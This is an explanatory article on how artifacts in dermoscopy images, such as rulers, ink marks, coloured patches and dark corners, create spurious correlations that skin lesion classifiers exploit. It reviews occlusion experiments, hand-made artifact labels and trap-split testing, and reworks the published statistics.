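# Artifact labels and trap splits for testing skin lesion classifiers

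## What are image artifacts in dermoscopy, and how can they mislead a classifier?

In dermoscopy, a doctor examines and photographs skin through a magnifying instrument with special lighting, held against the skin or just above it. Doctors use it mainly to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from moles and other harmless growths, and researchers have trained computer programs on dermoscopy photographs to do the same. The photographs often contain image artifacts, which are anything visible that is not part of the growth's own appearance, such as a ruler beside it or hairs and gel bubbles across it. If rulers appear more often beside cancers than beside moles, a program can learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer.

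In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled 3,466 dermoscopy images by hand for seven artifacts to find out how much classifiers depend on them. Their labels became the basis for tests that a classifier fails if it has learned to rely on the artifacts.

### The instrument and the classifier

Glare from bare skin hides the structures beneath it. Dermoscopy removes this reflection, which makes deeper levels of the skin visible, according to ISIC (the International Skin Imaging Collaboration). The doctor can either use ordinary light with gel or another liquid between the skin and the instrument, or use polarised light, which cuts the glare optically. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Camaj Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends ordinary light with liquid for structures near the surface and polarised light for deeper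 ones such as blood vessels.

A lesion is any area of skin that differs from the skin around it, and a lesion classifier is a program that takes an image of one and returns a diagnosis. The classifiers discussed here score each image to separate malignant (cancerous) lesions from benign (harmless) ones, and a higher score means the program rates cancer as more likely. Nearly all of them are neural networks. They are trained on images whose diagnosis is already known, ideally from a biopsy, by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its errors on those images are small. Because nothing in this process directs the network to the lesion, it can learn to use any pattern of pixels that reduces those errors, anywhere in the image.

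### Two collections of images

Most of this research draws on two sources. The larger is the ISIC Archive, which collects images from clinics in many countries, taken with many kinds of device. Kurtansky, in *From Principles to Practice*, counts 549,575 public images in the Archive. Most are other kinds of skin photograph. *IMA++* (2025), a dataset of lesion outlines for Archive images, reports a little over 120,000 public dermoscopy images. Since 2016 ISIC has also run competitions for diagnostic software, each with its own selection of images. The 2,594 images that Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled come from Tasks 1 and 2 of the 2018 competition, in which entrants had to outline lesions and the diagnostic structures inside them. These images cover melanoma and two benign diagnoses: nevus, the ordinary mole, and seborrheic keratosis, a common growth of the outer skin.

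The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy is a teaching collection, first issued on CD-ROM. Its images came from university hospitals in Naples, Graz and Florence, according to *Automatic Detection of Blue-White Veil and Related Structures in Dermoscopy Images* (2010). Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*, list 1,011 cases, 252 of them melanomas. Nearly every case has a dermoscopy image and a clinical image, which is an ordinary photograph of the same lesion. Each case also has labels for the seven-point checklist, in which a doctor adds up points for warning signs such as irregular streaks. Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database* offers the same material, known to computer scientists as Derm7pt, as a set of over 2,000 images. Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled the 872 dermoscopy images that had one of the three diagnoses found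 in their ISIC images.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, note that the frequencies of diagnoses in both collections are unlike those in any real population. One Atlas case in four is a melanoma, whereas melanomas are extremely rare among real moles, and the Atlas deliberately includes hard cases for teaching. Because people selected the images, whatever else is in them can also show patterns that would not appear in a clinic.

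### The seven artifacts

The seven labels cover dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) later labelled the same seven artifacts in other images, and their paper, *DermArtifactDB*, gives the fullest description of each.

Dark corners come from the instrument. Its lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, so the light falls off towards the edges and leaves the corners dim or black. The amount of black varies with the equipment. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) lists slide scans, video stills and lenses from 10 to 30 millimetres across among the sources of ISIC images. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC competition, or 36%.

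Hair can hide a lesion's border and texture. The gel used to suppress glare can cause two other artifacts. It can form a bright ring, called the gel border, where it meets the edge of the instrument, and air trapped in it appears as small round bubbles with sharp rims. Bubbles are easy to mistake for milia-like cysts, which are small, bright, round structures in the lesion that help in diagnosis.

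People add the remaining artifacts. A ruler, or part of one, shows the scale. Camaj Deda and colleagues ask for a scale so that doctors can follow a lesion's size over time, though they prefer a digital one, which cannot cover the skin. Ink marks come from a clinician's pen, typically used to outline an area of interest. Patches are coloured adhesive markers placed on the skin near the lesion. In the 2019 competition images, Wegley and colleagues found rulers in 3,445 images (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%).

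### How an artifact comes to track the diagnosis

Doctors learn that a diameter above 6 millimetres is a warning sign for melanoma, and Dermatology Times reports a study which concluded that all physicians, including dermatologists, need a ruler to judge size accurately. Doctors therefore have more reason to measure a mole that worries them than one that looks harmless. Since suspicious lesions are more often malignant, rulers appear more often beside cancers. A lesion's size is real medical evidence, but the presence of a ruler is only evidence that a doctor was worried.

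Artifacts can also correlate with the diagnosis when no one suspected anything. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) has a causal diagram in which how a hospital takes pictures produces the artifacts, and the hospital's part in the dataset links them to the diagnosis. Suppose one hospital sends mostly melanomas, photographed through a lens that leaves dark corners, and another sends mostly moles, photographed through a lens that does not. Dark corners are then correlated with melanoma in the pooled collection, although neither hospital did anything unusual.

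In both cases the result is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the diagnosis that holds in the collected data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, it breaks down at a clinic that measures every lesion or uses a different lens.

To put a number on such a link, sort the images into four cells.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact present | *a* | *b* |
| Artifact absent | *c* | *d* |

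The phi coefficient is then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Phi equals 1 if every malignant image has the artifact and no benign image does, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 if the artifact is equally common in both diagnoses. Bissoto, Valle and Avila report Spearman's coefficient, which replaces values by their ranks before correlating them. For two yes-or-no variables, Spearman's coefficient equals phi, because each variable's ranks also take only two values, in the same order.

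Phi can understate how reliable an artifact is as a shortcut. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a set of 21,654 ISIC images with 2,284 malignant and 19,370 benign lesions, in which 9,209 of the benign images contain a coloured patch. Researchers who use this set sort it into benign with patch, benign without patch, and cancerous, with no group for cancers with patches (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023). If we assume there are no such cancers, then *a* = 0, *b* = 9,209, *c* = 2,284 and *d* = 10,161, and phi is about −0.30. This is only a moderate correlation, but a network that learns "patch means benign" will be right on every image with a patch, which is 43% of the collection.

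A classifier can learn to exploit an artifact even when its link to the diagnosis is much weaker. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger and colleagues (2019) found some kind of measure beside about 13% of the cancers and 5% of the benign lesions in their ISIC images, though they call the count very rough. With the class sizes above, those percentages give a phi of only about 0.10, but the networks still learned to exploit the rulers.

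### Scoring a classifier

The usual measure of a classifier in this field is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Five images are enough to show how an artifact can mislead a classifier. In this example, two images show malignant lesions and three show benign ones. A hypothetical classifier learns nothing useful from the lesions but adds 0.3 to its score whenever it detects a ruler.

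| Lesion | Rulers beside the malignant lesions | No rulers | Rulers beside the benign lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Malignant 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Benign 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Benign 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Benign 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **AUC** | **0.83** | **0.50** | **0.17** |

Two malignant and three benign images make six pairs. In the first column, the malignant image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Without rulers, it has the higher score in three, and the AUC is 0.5, the level expected from chance. With the rulers moved to the benign lesions, it has the higher score in only one, and the AUC drops to 0.17. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the classifier is still responding to something that separates the two groups, but is mostly ranking benign images above malignant ones.

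Putting a ruler beside all five lesions would add 0.3 to every score and leave the AUC at 0.50. Ink presumably had a similar effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, for which Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas before and after applying a violet surgical marker. They tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. With the ink, its specificity, the share of benign lesions that it correctly passes as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, presumably because the ink was on both moles and melanomas and raised most scores together. An artifact lowers the AUC most when it appears only on benign lesions and raises their scores, or only on melanomas and lowers theirs.

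Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was over-represented among the melanomas in the network's training images. In the training images of the 2019 ISIC competition, by contrast, pen marks were more common with actinic keratosis (a sun-damage lesion) and basal cell carcinoma than with melanoma. For that collection, Bissoto reports average recall (the share of melanomas recognised) of 0.70 for melanomas overall and 0.53 for those with pen marks. The same pen mark can therefore make a classifier more or less likely to predict melanoma, depending on its training images.

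### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the problem

Researchers usually test a classifier with a random split. They shuffle a collection of images, train on one part, say 70%, and test on the rest. Because the test images are new to the classifier, this guards against memorising but not against artifacts. If 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones have rulers, a random 30% of the collection will have rulers in about the same proportions. Rulers are then as useful for predicting malignancy in the test as they were in training, so a classifier that uses them gets a higher score. This is one reason Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues expected optimistic results when they trained and tested on parts of the same collection.

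Testing only on images that contain the patches can favor the wrong network. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* compares an ordinary network with a copy trained further using 292 images on which people marked the patches as irrelevant. The ordinary network was more accurate on test images with the patches left in. With the patches removed, the retrained copy was more accurate, and the ordinary network classified about half of the benign lesions as malignant.

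Bissoto and colleagues point out that a classifier that doesn't rely on artifacts may well score worse than one that does on the same test set, because it has given up clues that work there. But a lower score doesn't show that a classifier has stopped using artifacts, since a bad classifier also scores low. A test in which the artifacts suggest the wrong diagnosis would separate the two.

A trap split, or "trap set" in the papers, divides a collection so that artifacts correlate with diagnosis more strongly than usual in the training images and in the opposite direction in the test images. A classifier that relies on the artifacts will then rank the test lesions badly, while the performance of one that relies on the lesions themselves should drop much less.

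## How well can a classifier do when the lesion is hidden?

In 2019, a year before they published their trap splits, Bissoto and colleagues tested more directly what networks learn from skin images. They covered the lesions with black boxes and trained networks on what was left. A network that depends on the lesion should then do no better than chance, but theirs reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on full images. This result can't be attributed to artifacts alone, because the boxes left ordinary skin visible and revealed some information about the lesion's size and position.

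### Four versions of every image

The experiment used the 2,594 images of the ISIC 2018 subset. About 20% of them show melanomas, 72% nevi and 8% seborrheic keratoses, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022). Bissoto and colleagues scaled each image to 299 by 299 pixels and prepared four versions, each with less medical information than the one before:

- **Full image.** Nothing is hidden.
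- **Lesion blacked out.** Every pixel inside the lesion is black. Its colours and internal structures are gone, but its outline is still there, and so are its size and the skin around it.
- **Lesion boxed.** A black rectangle covers the lesion and its outline. The size of the rectangle still shows roughly how big the lesion is.
- **Large box.** The rectangle measures at least 250 by 250 pixels, to hide the size too. Lesions that need a bigger box get one.

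If the lesion is in the middle of the image, a box of 250 by 250 pixels centred on it covers 62,500 of the image's 89,401 pixels, or 70%, and leaves a strip about 25 pixels wide on every side. If the lesion is 50 pixels to the right of the middle, the box runs off the right-hand edge and covers only 63% of the image, and the strip on the left grows to about 75 pixels.

The team used Inception-v4, an image-recognition network that had already learned from a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on the skin images. They trained separate networks for each version and tested them on images altered in the same way. For the test within ISIC they made ten random splits, with 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, and used the same ten for all four versions. For a harder test they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the 872 images from the Atlas, again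 ten times. Bissoto and colleagues list the average AUCs in their 2020 paper:

| Version | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Lesion boxed | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Large box | 0.711 | 0.715 |

The margins they give are all below 0.02. As a check, they trained and tested a network on black images, and its AUC was 0.50, as expected.

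Blacking out the lesion lowers the AUC by 0.09 on the ISIC images, and hiding the outline as well lowers it by only another 0.002. Bissoto and colleagues saw a further fall at this step and concluded that the border is an essential feature, but the fall on ISIC is far too small to support that. The large box lowers the AUC again, to 0.711. This is 0.211 above chance, or 58% of the original margin of 0.363.

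The Atlas column rules out some mundane explanations, such as duplicate images. The survey of segmentation research mentions duplicates within the ISIC competition sets. If copies of one photograph ended up in both the training and the test images, a network could match the surroundings to a diagnosis from training, but that can't explain an AUC of 0.715 on a separate collection. The Atlas result has its own weakness, because the Atlas has no hand-drawn lesion outlines. The team had another network draw them, and any part of a lesion that it missed may have stayed visible. This is less of a worry with the large box, which usually extends well beyond the lesion.

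Bissoto and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving networks medical information and little else. The ISIC images come with maps of five structures that doctors look for, such as streaks and globules. Networks trained on these maps did worse than networks trained on images with the lesion blacked out or boxed. Adding the maps to the full images did not help. The structures may still be useful for diagnosis, because the maps show where a structure is but not whether it looks regular or irregular, which doctors often want to know. The team suggests that this missing detail may have limited the networks' performance.

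Since each version had its own networks, these AUCs measure how much a network can learn from the leftover pixels. A network trained on full images can also learn from the lesion, and may use those pixels much less.

### The comparison with dermatologists

Bissoto and colleagues called their result shocking, in part because 0.71 is higher than the 0.67 that dermatologists scored in an earlier benchmark. *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019) reports that benchmark. Slightly more than half of the 157 were still training as specialists. Each looked at 100 dermoscopy images from the ISIC Archive, 20 of melanomas and 80 of nevi, and decided whether to biopsy or otherwise treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. On average, they chose biopsy or other treatment for 74.1% of the melanomas (sensitivity) and reassurance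 for 60.0% of the nevi (specificity).

The 0.67 is the average of those two percentages. For yes-or-no answers this really is the AUC. Call the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *p*, and draw one melanoma and one nevus at random. The doctor ranks them correctly by choosing to act on the melanoma and to reassure for the nevus, which happens with probability *sp*. If the doctor gives both the same answer, the pair is a tie and counts as half:

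$$\text{AUC} = sp + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-p) + (1-s)p\big] = \frac{s+p}{2}$$

The network had an advantage here because it gives each image a graded score and so has hardly any ties. For a fairer comparison, we can turn its scores into yes-or-no answers with a single cutoff. If the scores of malignant and benign lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.711 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 65% each at the best cutoff. The AUC of the yes-or-no answers would then be about 0.65, slightly below the dermatologists. The network with the smaller box would get about 0.70, still above them.

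A more serious problem is that the doctors and the networks were tested on different images. Human scores vary a great deal with the images:

- In *Computer algorithms show potential for improving dermatologists' accuracy to diagnose cutaneous melanoma* (2020), eight dermatologists scored 0.74 and nine trainees 0.66 on 150 ISIC images, which covered the same three diagnoses as the occlusion study.
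- A review, *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging*, lists a study in which 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79 on another 100 images.
- In a second survey by Brinker and colleagues, 145 dermatologists scored 0.77 on ordinary photographs. Dermoscopy normally helps doctors, so the team put the lower score on dermoscopy images down largely to which images they had selected.

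Bissoto and colleagues noticed the same thing in the Atlas, where the checklist scores supplied with the cases separate melanomas from the rest with an AUC of 0.917. They took the gap between that and 0.67 as a sign that the Atlas is full of teaching examples. By the same reasoning, 0.67 on one set of images is a poor benchmark for a network tested on another.

A fair comparison would run the boxed networks on Brinker's 100 images, after removing those images from the training data. In *AI outperformed every dermatologist in dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Pham, Luong and colleagues (2021) did this with networks that could use the whole image. A standard network from the same family as Inception-v4 scored between 0.840 and 0.898, depending on how they trained it, and their own tuned system scored 0.944. Bissoto and colleagues tested their networks only on the ISIC subset and the Atlas, so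 we don't know whether a network can beat dermatologists who see the lesion when it is hidden from the network. Their main finding doesn't depend on the answer, because 0.71 is far above chance.

### Taking away the background too

In the 2020 follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion, in both training and test images, with the same blurry picture, made by averaging all the training images pixel by pixel. They then repeated all four versions with the same network, settings and splits.

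The second column below lists what can still differ from one image to the next, as inferred from how the images were made.

| Version, on the average background | What still differs between images | ISIC | Change from real background | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | The lesion and anything lying across it | 0.815 | −0.048 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | The lesion's outline, size and position | 0.727 | −0.046 | 0.690 |
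| Lesion boxed | The box's width, height and position | 0.670 | −0.101 | 0.672 |
| Large box | The box's position, and its size if over 250 pixels | 0.598 | −0.113 | 0.641 |

In the bottom row, both the lesion and its surroundings are gone. Every image is the same blurry picture with a black box on it, yet the AUC is 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas. The network can only be using the box. Part of the clue must be the box's position. The other part is its size, because a box is larger than 250 pixels only when the lesion fills more than five-sixths of the frame in at least one direction. The large box was supposed to hide the lesion's size, but it doesn't do so for the biggest lesions.

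Bissoto and colleagues found some direct evidence for this reading. They picked an image, found the images that the network represented most similarly, and looked at what those had in common. Networks trained on boxed images grouped them largely by the size and position of the lesion, and no longer mixed large lesions with small ones. One network, trained on average backgrounds, even grouped together images whose patches were no longer there. The team attributes this to lesion position, since these images had a similar layout. They chose the starting images by hand, so this is an illustration and not a measurement, but it suggests that a lesion's position can stand in for an artifact the network cannot detect.

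The box reveals the lesion's size, which is real medical evidence. But Bissoto and colleagues point out that photographers follow no common rule about how much of the frame a lesion should fill. Its size in pixels therefore depends on the magnification as well as on the lesion. The lesion's position is harder to defend as evidence, because it depends on how someone aimed the camera and has no obvious connection to the disease.

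A large part of the original result could come from the size and position of the box rather than from the surrounding skin and artifacts. With the large box, the network's AUC on ISIC was 0.211 above chance with real surroundings and 0.098 above chance with the average background, a little under half as much. With the smaller box, the figures were 0.271 and 0.170, so the box alone could account for 63% of the result. These shares are rough, because AUCs don't add up neatly and the surroundings may partly repeat information that the box already provides.

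### Whole images or lesions alone?

A network shown only the lesion does worse than one also shown its surroundings, by 0.048 on ISIC and 0.064 on the Atlas (top row of the second table). If the surroundings contained only spurious correlations specific to ISIC, removing them should have helped on the Atlas, or at least done no harm. So either the surroundings contain real medical information, or the two collections share some spurious correlations, as Bissoto and colleagues suspected in 2019. Errors in the Atlas outlines may also explain some of the loss, since a bad outline cuts away part of the lesion.

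Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, also compared training on whole images, on the lesion alone and on the background alone, using ISIC 2018 and two other dermoscopy collections, HAM10000 and PH2. Whole images worked best. This supports the earlier finding that the surroundings help a network, but the background was no substitute for the whole image. As with the average backgrounds, the comparison cannot show whether the help comes from skin or from artifacts.

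Jin and Ghassemi also filtered the images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, which remain when a photograph is blurred. High frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. They found the low frequencies essential for predicting melanoma, which is evidence against the idea that thin, sharp artifacts such as hairs and ruler ticks are enough for a network on their own. But dark corners and coloured patches also survive blurring, as do the lesion's overall size and colour, so a network that depends on low frequencies could be using any of these. Jin and Ghassemi then tested for artifacts more directly by inserting single artifacts into images.

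*The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, 2026) reports that networks that focused more on the lesion diagnosed better. Donde trained networks on HAM10000 images with everything outside the lesion painted white, either before training them on ordinary images or mixed in with ordinary images. The result is compatible with what Jin and Ghassemi found, although it seems to conflict with it, because Donde's networks also trained on whole images.

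The evidence that focusing on the lesion made the difference is also thin. One person judged by eye, from heat maps of 40 images, whether a network was focusing on the lesion. Three methods of drawing the heat maps gave different results even for the baseline, an ordinary network, placing its focus off the lesion in 17, 4 and 11 of the 40 images. A network that had to locate the lesion as well as classify it did far worse than the baseline. Its F1 score, which combines the share of melanomas found with the share of melanoma predictions that are correct, was 0.348 against 0.743, though it also had fewer images to train on.

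### From artifacts alone?

The cleanest way to measure what artifacts can do alone is to discard the image and predict the diagnosis from artifact labels. For one label, the formula for yes-or-no answers gives the result at once. If a share *m* of malignant images and a share *b* of benign images contain the artifact, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m-b}{2}$$

By the rough count in the previous section, 13% of cancers and 5% of benign lesions have a ruler in the image. A predictor that uses only the presence of a ruler has an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. In the set of 21,654 ISIC images, 48% of the benign lesions have a coloured patch. If none of the cancers do, predicting cancer from the absence of a patch alone gives an AUC of 0.74. The dataset in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* has a similar pattern, with patches only in benign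 images. The network in that study relied on the patches, but it still classified many of those images correctly after the researchers removed them. An artifact can therefore be a strong predictor even when a network can also use other evidence.

A single artifact could produce the AUC of 0.711 in the large-box experiment only if it were 42 percentage points more common in one diagnosis than in the other. That is unlikely in the ISIC 2018 subset, where Bissoto and colleagues describe the correlations between their artifact labels and the diagnosis as modest. Several artifacts together might predict the diagnosis better than one. It would be easy to check this by fitting a simple formula that predicts the diagnosis from the seven yes-or-no labels and measuring its AUC, but they report no such test in either paper. They showed that networks can detect artifacts with 90% of the image covered,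 so a classifier could have used them in the large-box experiment.

"High accuracy from artifacts alone" is therefore an overstatement. An AUC of 0.711 means that the network ranks about 29 of every 100 malignant–benign pairs in the wrong order. AUC also isn't accuracy, which would be 80% for a classifier that called every lesion benign in a collection with 20% melanomas. The word "alone" is the bigger mistake, because the box itself could account for close to half of the result, and the rest comes from the surroundings, which include skin. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues thought the edges of the images were unlikely to contain medically useful information, because none of the doctors' checklists refer to them. A year later, they acknowledged that the skin around a lesion might provide legitimate context.

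The experiments show that networks can perform well above chance without seeing the lesion's colour, structure or border, and that this carries over from ISIC to the Atlas. Artifacts are probably part of the reason, but measuring how much they contribute requires knowing which images contain them.

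## How were the images labelled, and what do the labels show?

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues recorded by hand which of the seven artifacts appear in each of the 2,594 images of the ISIC 2018 subset and 872 dermoscopy images from the Atlas. None of the seven was strongly linked to the diagnosis, although a strong link would be expected if networks had been using these artifacts to predict the diagnosis when the lesions were hidden.

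### What the labels record

Each image has seven yes-or-no labels, 24,262 in all. Each label records only whether an artifact is present, not its position, size or colour. Bissoto and colleagues published the labels with their image sets and source code.

The paper says very little about how the images were labelled. It thanks a colleague for the annotation tool, but doesn't say who labelled the images, how many people took part or whether any was a dermatologist. It gives no rule for borderline cases, such as a single stray hair, and no figure for how often two people would agree on a label.

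Gómez-Martínez and colleagues criticise the 2020 labels for this lack of a defined procedure. In their own collection, any visible part of an artifact counts, even one hair or one tick of a ruler. A computer-vision researcher and a dermatologist independently made 10,711 of the yes-or-no decisions and agreed on 94.3% of them. Two people who label at random will also agree fairly often, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa:

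$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.88 overall, with 1.00 for patches, 0.98 for rulers and 0.96 for dark corners, but only 0.76 for gel bubbles and 0.69 for gel borders. These decisions were probably harder than average, because two automatic detectors had disagreed on most of them. But both people could see the detectors' answers, which may have made them more likely to agree. Different people labelled the 2020 images, but these figures suggest that the 2020 labels are more reliable for rulers and patches than for gel.

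### How strongly each artifact is linked to the diagnosis

The slides of Bissoto and colleagues' 2020 workshop talk list the Spearman correlations between artifacts and malignancy. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) reported the same statistic for a larger set of images from the 2019 ISIC competition. They had no hand-made labels for those images, so they used labels inferred by classifiers trained on the 2018 labels. The second column gives their figures for the 12,360 training images of a random split.

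| Artifact | ISIC 2018 subset, labelled by hand | ISIC 2019, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Hair | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Ruler | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Patches | −0.13 | −0.14 |

A positive correlation means the artifact is more common with malignant lesions. In a sample of 2,594 images, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.04 in either direction. The correlation for gel bubbles is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while the others are probably real but small.

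To see how small, let *p* be the share of images that are malignant and *q* the share that contain the artifact. As before, *m* and *b* are the shares of malignant and benign images with the artifact. The phi coefficient then gives the gap between them:

$$m - b = \phi\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}}$$

About 20% of the ISIC 2018 subset is malignant. At that rate, the gap between how often an artifact appears in malignant and in benign images is at most 1.25 times phi, and it reaches that maximum when half of all images contain the artifact. Patches have the strongest correlation, and their gap is at most 16 percentage points, so a predictor that uses only the patch label can't have an AUC above 0.58 on these images. The limit for rulers is 0.56. No single labelled artifact comes close to the AUC of 0.711 that networks reached with the large box over the lesion.

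Dark corners, hair, rulers and patches have similar correlations in both columns. The correlation for gel borders disappears in the larger set, and the one for ink changes sign. This could be because the 2019 images include more kinds of benign lesion, or because their labels come from classifiers.

### Two explanations, and a third

Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations for how networks could do so well when every labelled artifact is a poor clue. The networks might combine many weak clues into a stronger one. Or the images might differ in ways that people cannot see but a network can easily detect, for example because of small differences in equipment or procedure. They think the second explanation is more likely, but note that both could be true.

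The published correlations allow a rough check on the first explanation. Suppose the seven artifacts occur independently of one another. The squared correlation between the diagnosis and the best weighted sum of the labels is then the sum of the seven squared correlations:

$$R^2 = 0.08^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.055$$

Suppose also that the weighted sum follows a bell curve of the same width in malignant and benign images. The distance *d* between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the resulting AUC are

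$$d = \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{p(1-p)(1-R^2)}} \approx 0.60, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.66$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

So the seven artifacts together could reach an AUC of about 0.66, although none can exceed 0.58 alone. The box alone, on an average background, gave 0.598. Combining it with the artifacts under the same assumptions gives about 0.69, close to 0.711. This estimate is probably too high, because artifacts that tend to occur together provide some of the same information, and a network can't detect them perfectly when most of the image is covered. Still, the weak correlations are no reason to dismiss the first explanation, and Bissoto and colleagues may have been too quick to prefer the second.

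Some evidence also supports the second explanation. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, learned from ISIC that an image's dimensions are a good guide to the instrument that took it. Eight sizes accounted for 98% of their training images, which came from the 2017 and 2020 competitions. They trained networks to diagnose lesions while removing information about the original image size from the networks' internal features. They had already scaled every image to 256 by 256 pixels, so a network could recognise the instrument only from the image's appearance.

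With one removal method, the AUC on dermoscopy images in Brinker's benchmark rose from 0.853 to 0.908, as expected if traces of the instrument had been misleading the network. On the Atlas it barely changed (0.819 to 0.817), and two other methods lowered the AUC on both sets. The benchmark has only 20 melanomas, so the gain could also be due to chance.

Two experiments that Bissoto and colleagues don't report would help to separate the explanations. The first, mentioned in the previous section, is to fit a formula to the seven labels, which would replace the estimate of 0.66 with a measurement. The second is to repeat the large-box experiment using only images without any of the seven artifacts. If the AUC fell from 0.71 to about 0.60, which the box alone allows, the artifacts would probably be the cause of the difference. If it stayed near 0.71, the networks would have to be using something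 the labels don't cover, which could be an invisible trace of the equipment or real medical information in the skin. Comparing images from a single instrument would help to tell which.

A third possibility is that people can see the clue, but a yes-or-no label is too coarse to capture it. Suppose dark corners were equally common in images of melanomas and moles, but always large with melanomas and small with moles. The label would not correlate with the diagnosis, but a network could still predict the diagnosis from the size of the corners.

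Two studies suggest that the size of the dark area in an image affects a network's diagnosis. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, added black frames to images and observed how a trained network's diagnoses changed. Thin frames mostly turned malignant predictions into benign ones, and large frames did the opposite. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* trained a network only on images without dark corners and tested it on images that had them. The network correctly classified 32% of the non-melanomas with small dark corners, but only 1% of those with large ones. It could not have learned a link between dark corners and melanoma in training, but it may have treated large black areas as it treats dark lesions.

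### Can networks detect the artifacts?

A network can only exploit an artifact that it can recognise in some form. To test whether networks can recognise the artifacts, Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate Inception-v4 network for each one to predict the artifact label instead of the diagnosis. They used full images and then images with a black box over 90% of the pixels. They also trained detectors on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas. The AUC here is the probability that a detector scores a random image with the artifact higher than a random image without it.

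| Artifact | ISIC, full image | ISIC, 90% covered | Atlas, full image | Atlas, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 | 0.927 |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| Gel border | 0.934 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| Ruler | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 | 0.501 |
| Patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | – | – |

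On full ISIC images, the detectors do very well on everything except gel bubbles, which people also find hard to label. Covering 90% of the image hardly affects patch detection, presumably because patches are large, brightly coloured and often near the edge. The other AUCs fall by 0.10 to 0.16 but stay well above chance.

The Atlas has no gel borders or patches, and the other five detectors all do worse there on full images. The ruler detector falls from 0.982 to 0.703 and the ink detector from 0.978 to 0.757. With 90% of the image covered, the ink detector is no better than guessing. Oddly, covering most of the image improves detection of dark corners, but this result may depend on very few images. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found dark corners in only 1.7% (about 17) of the 1,011 dermoscopy images they labelled from the Atlas.

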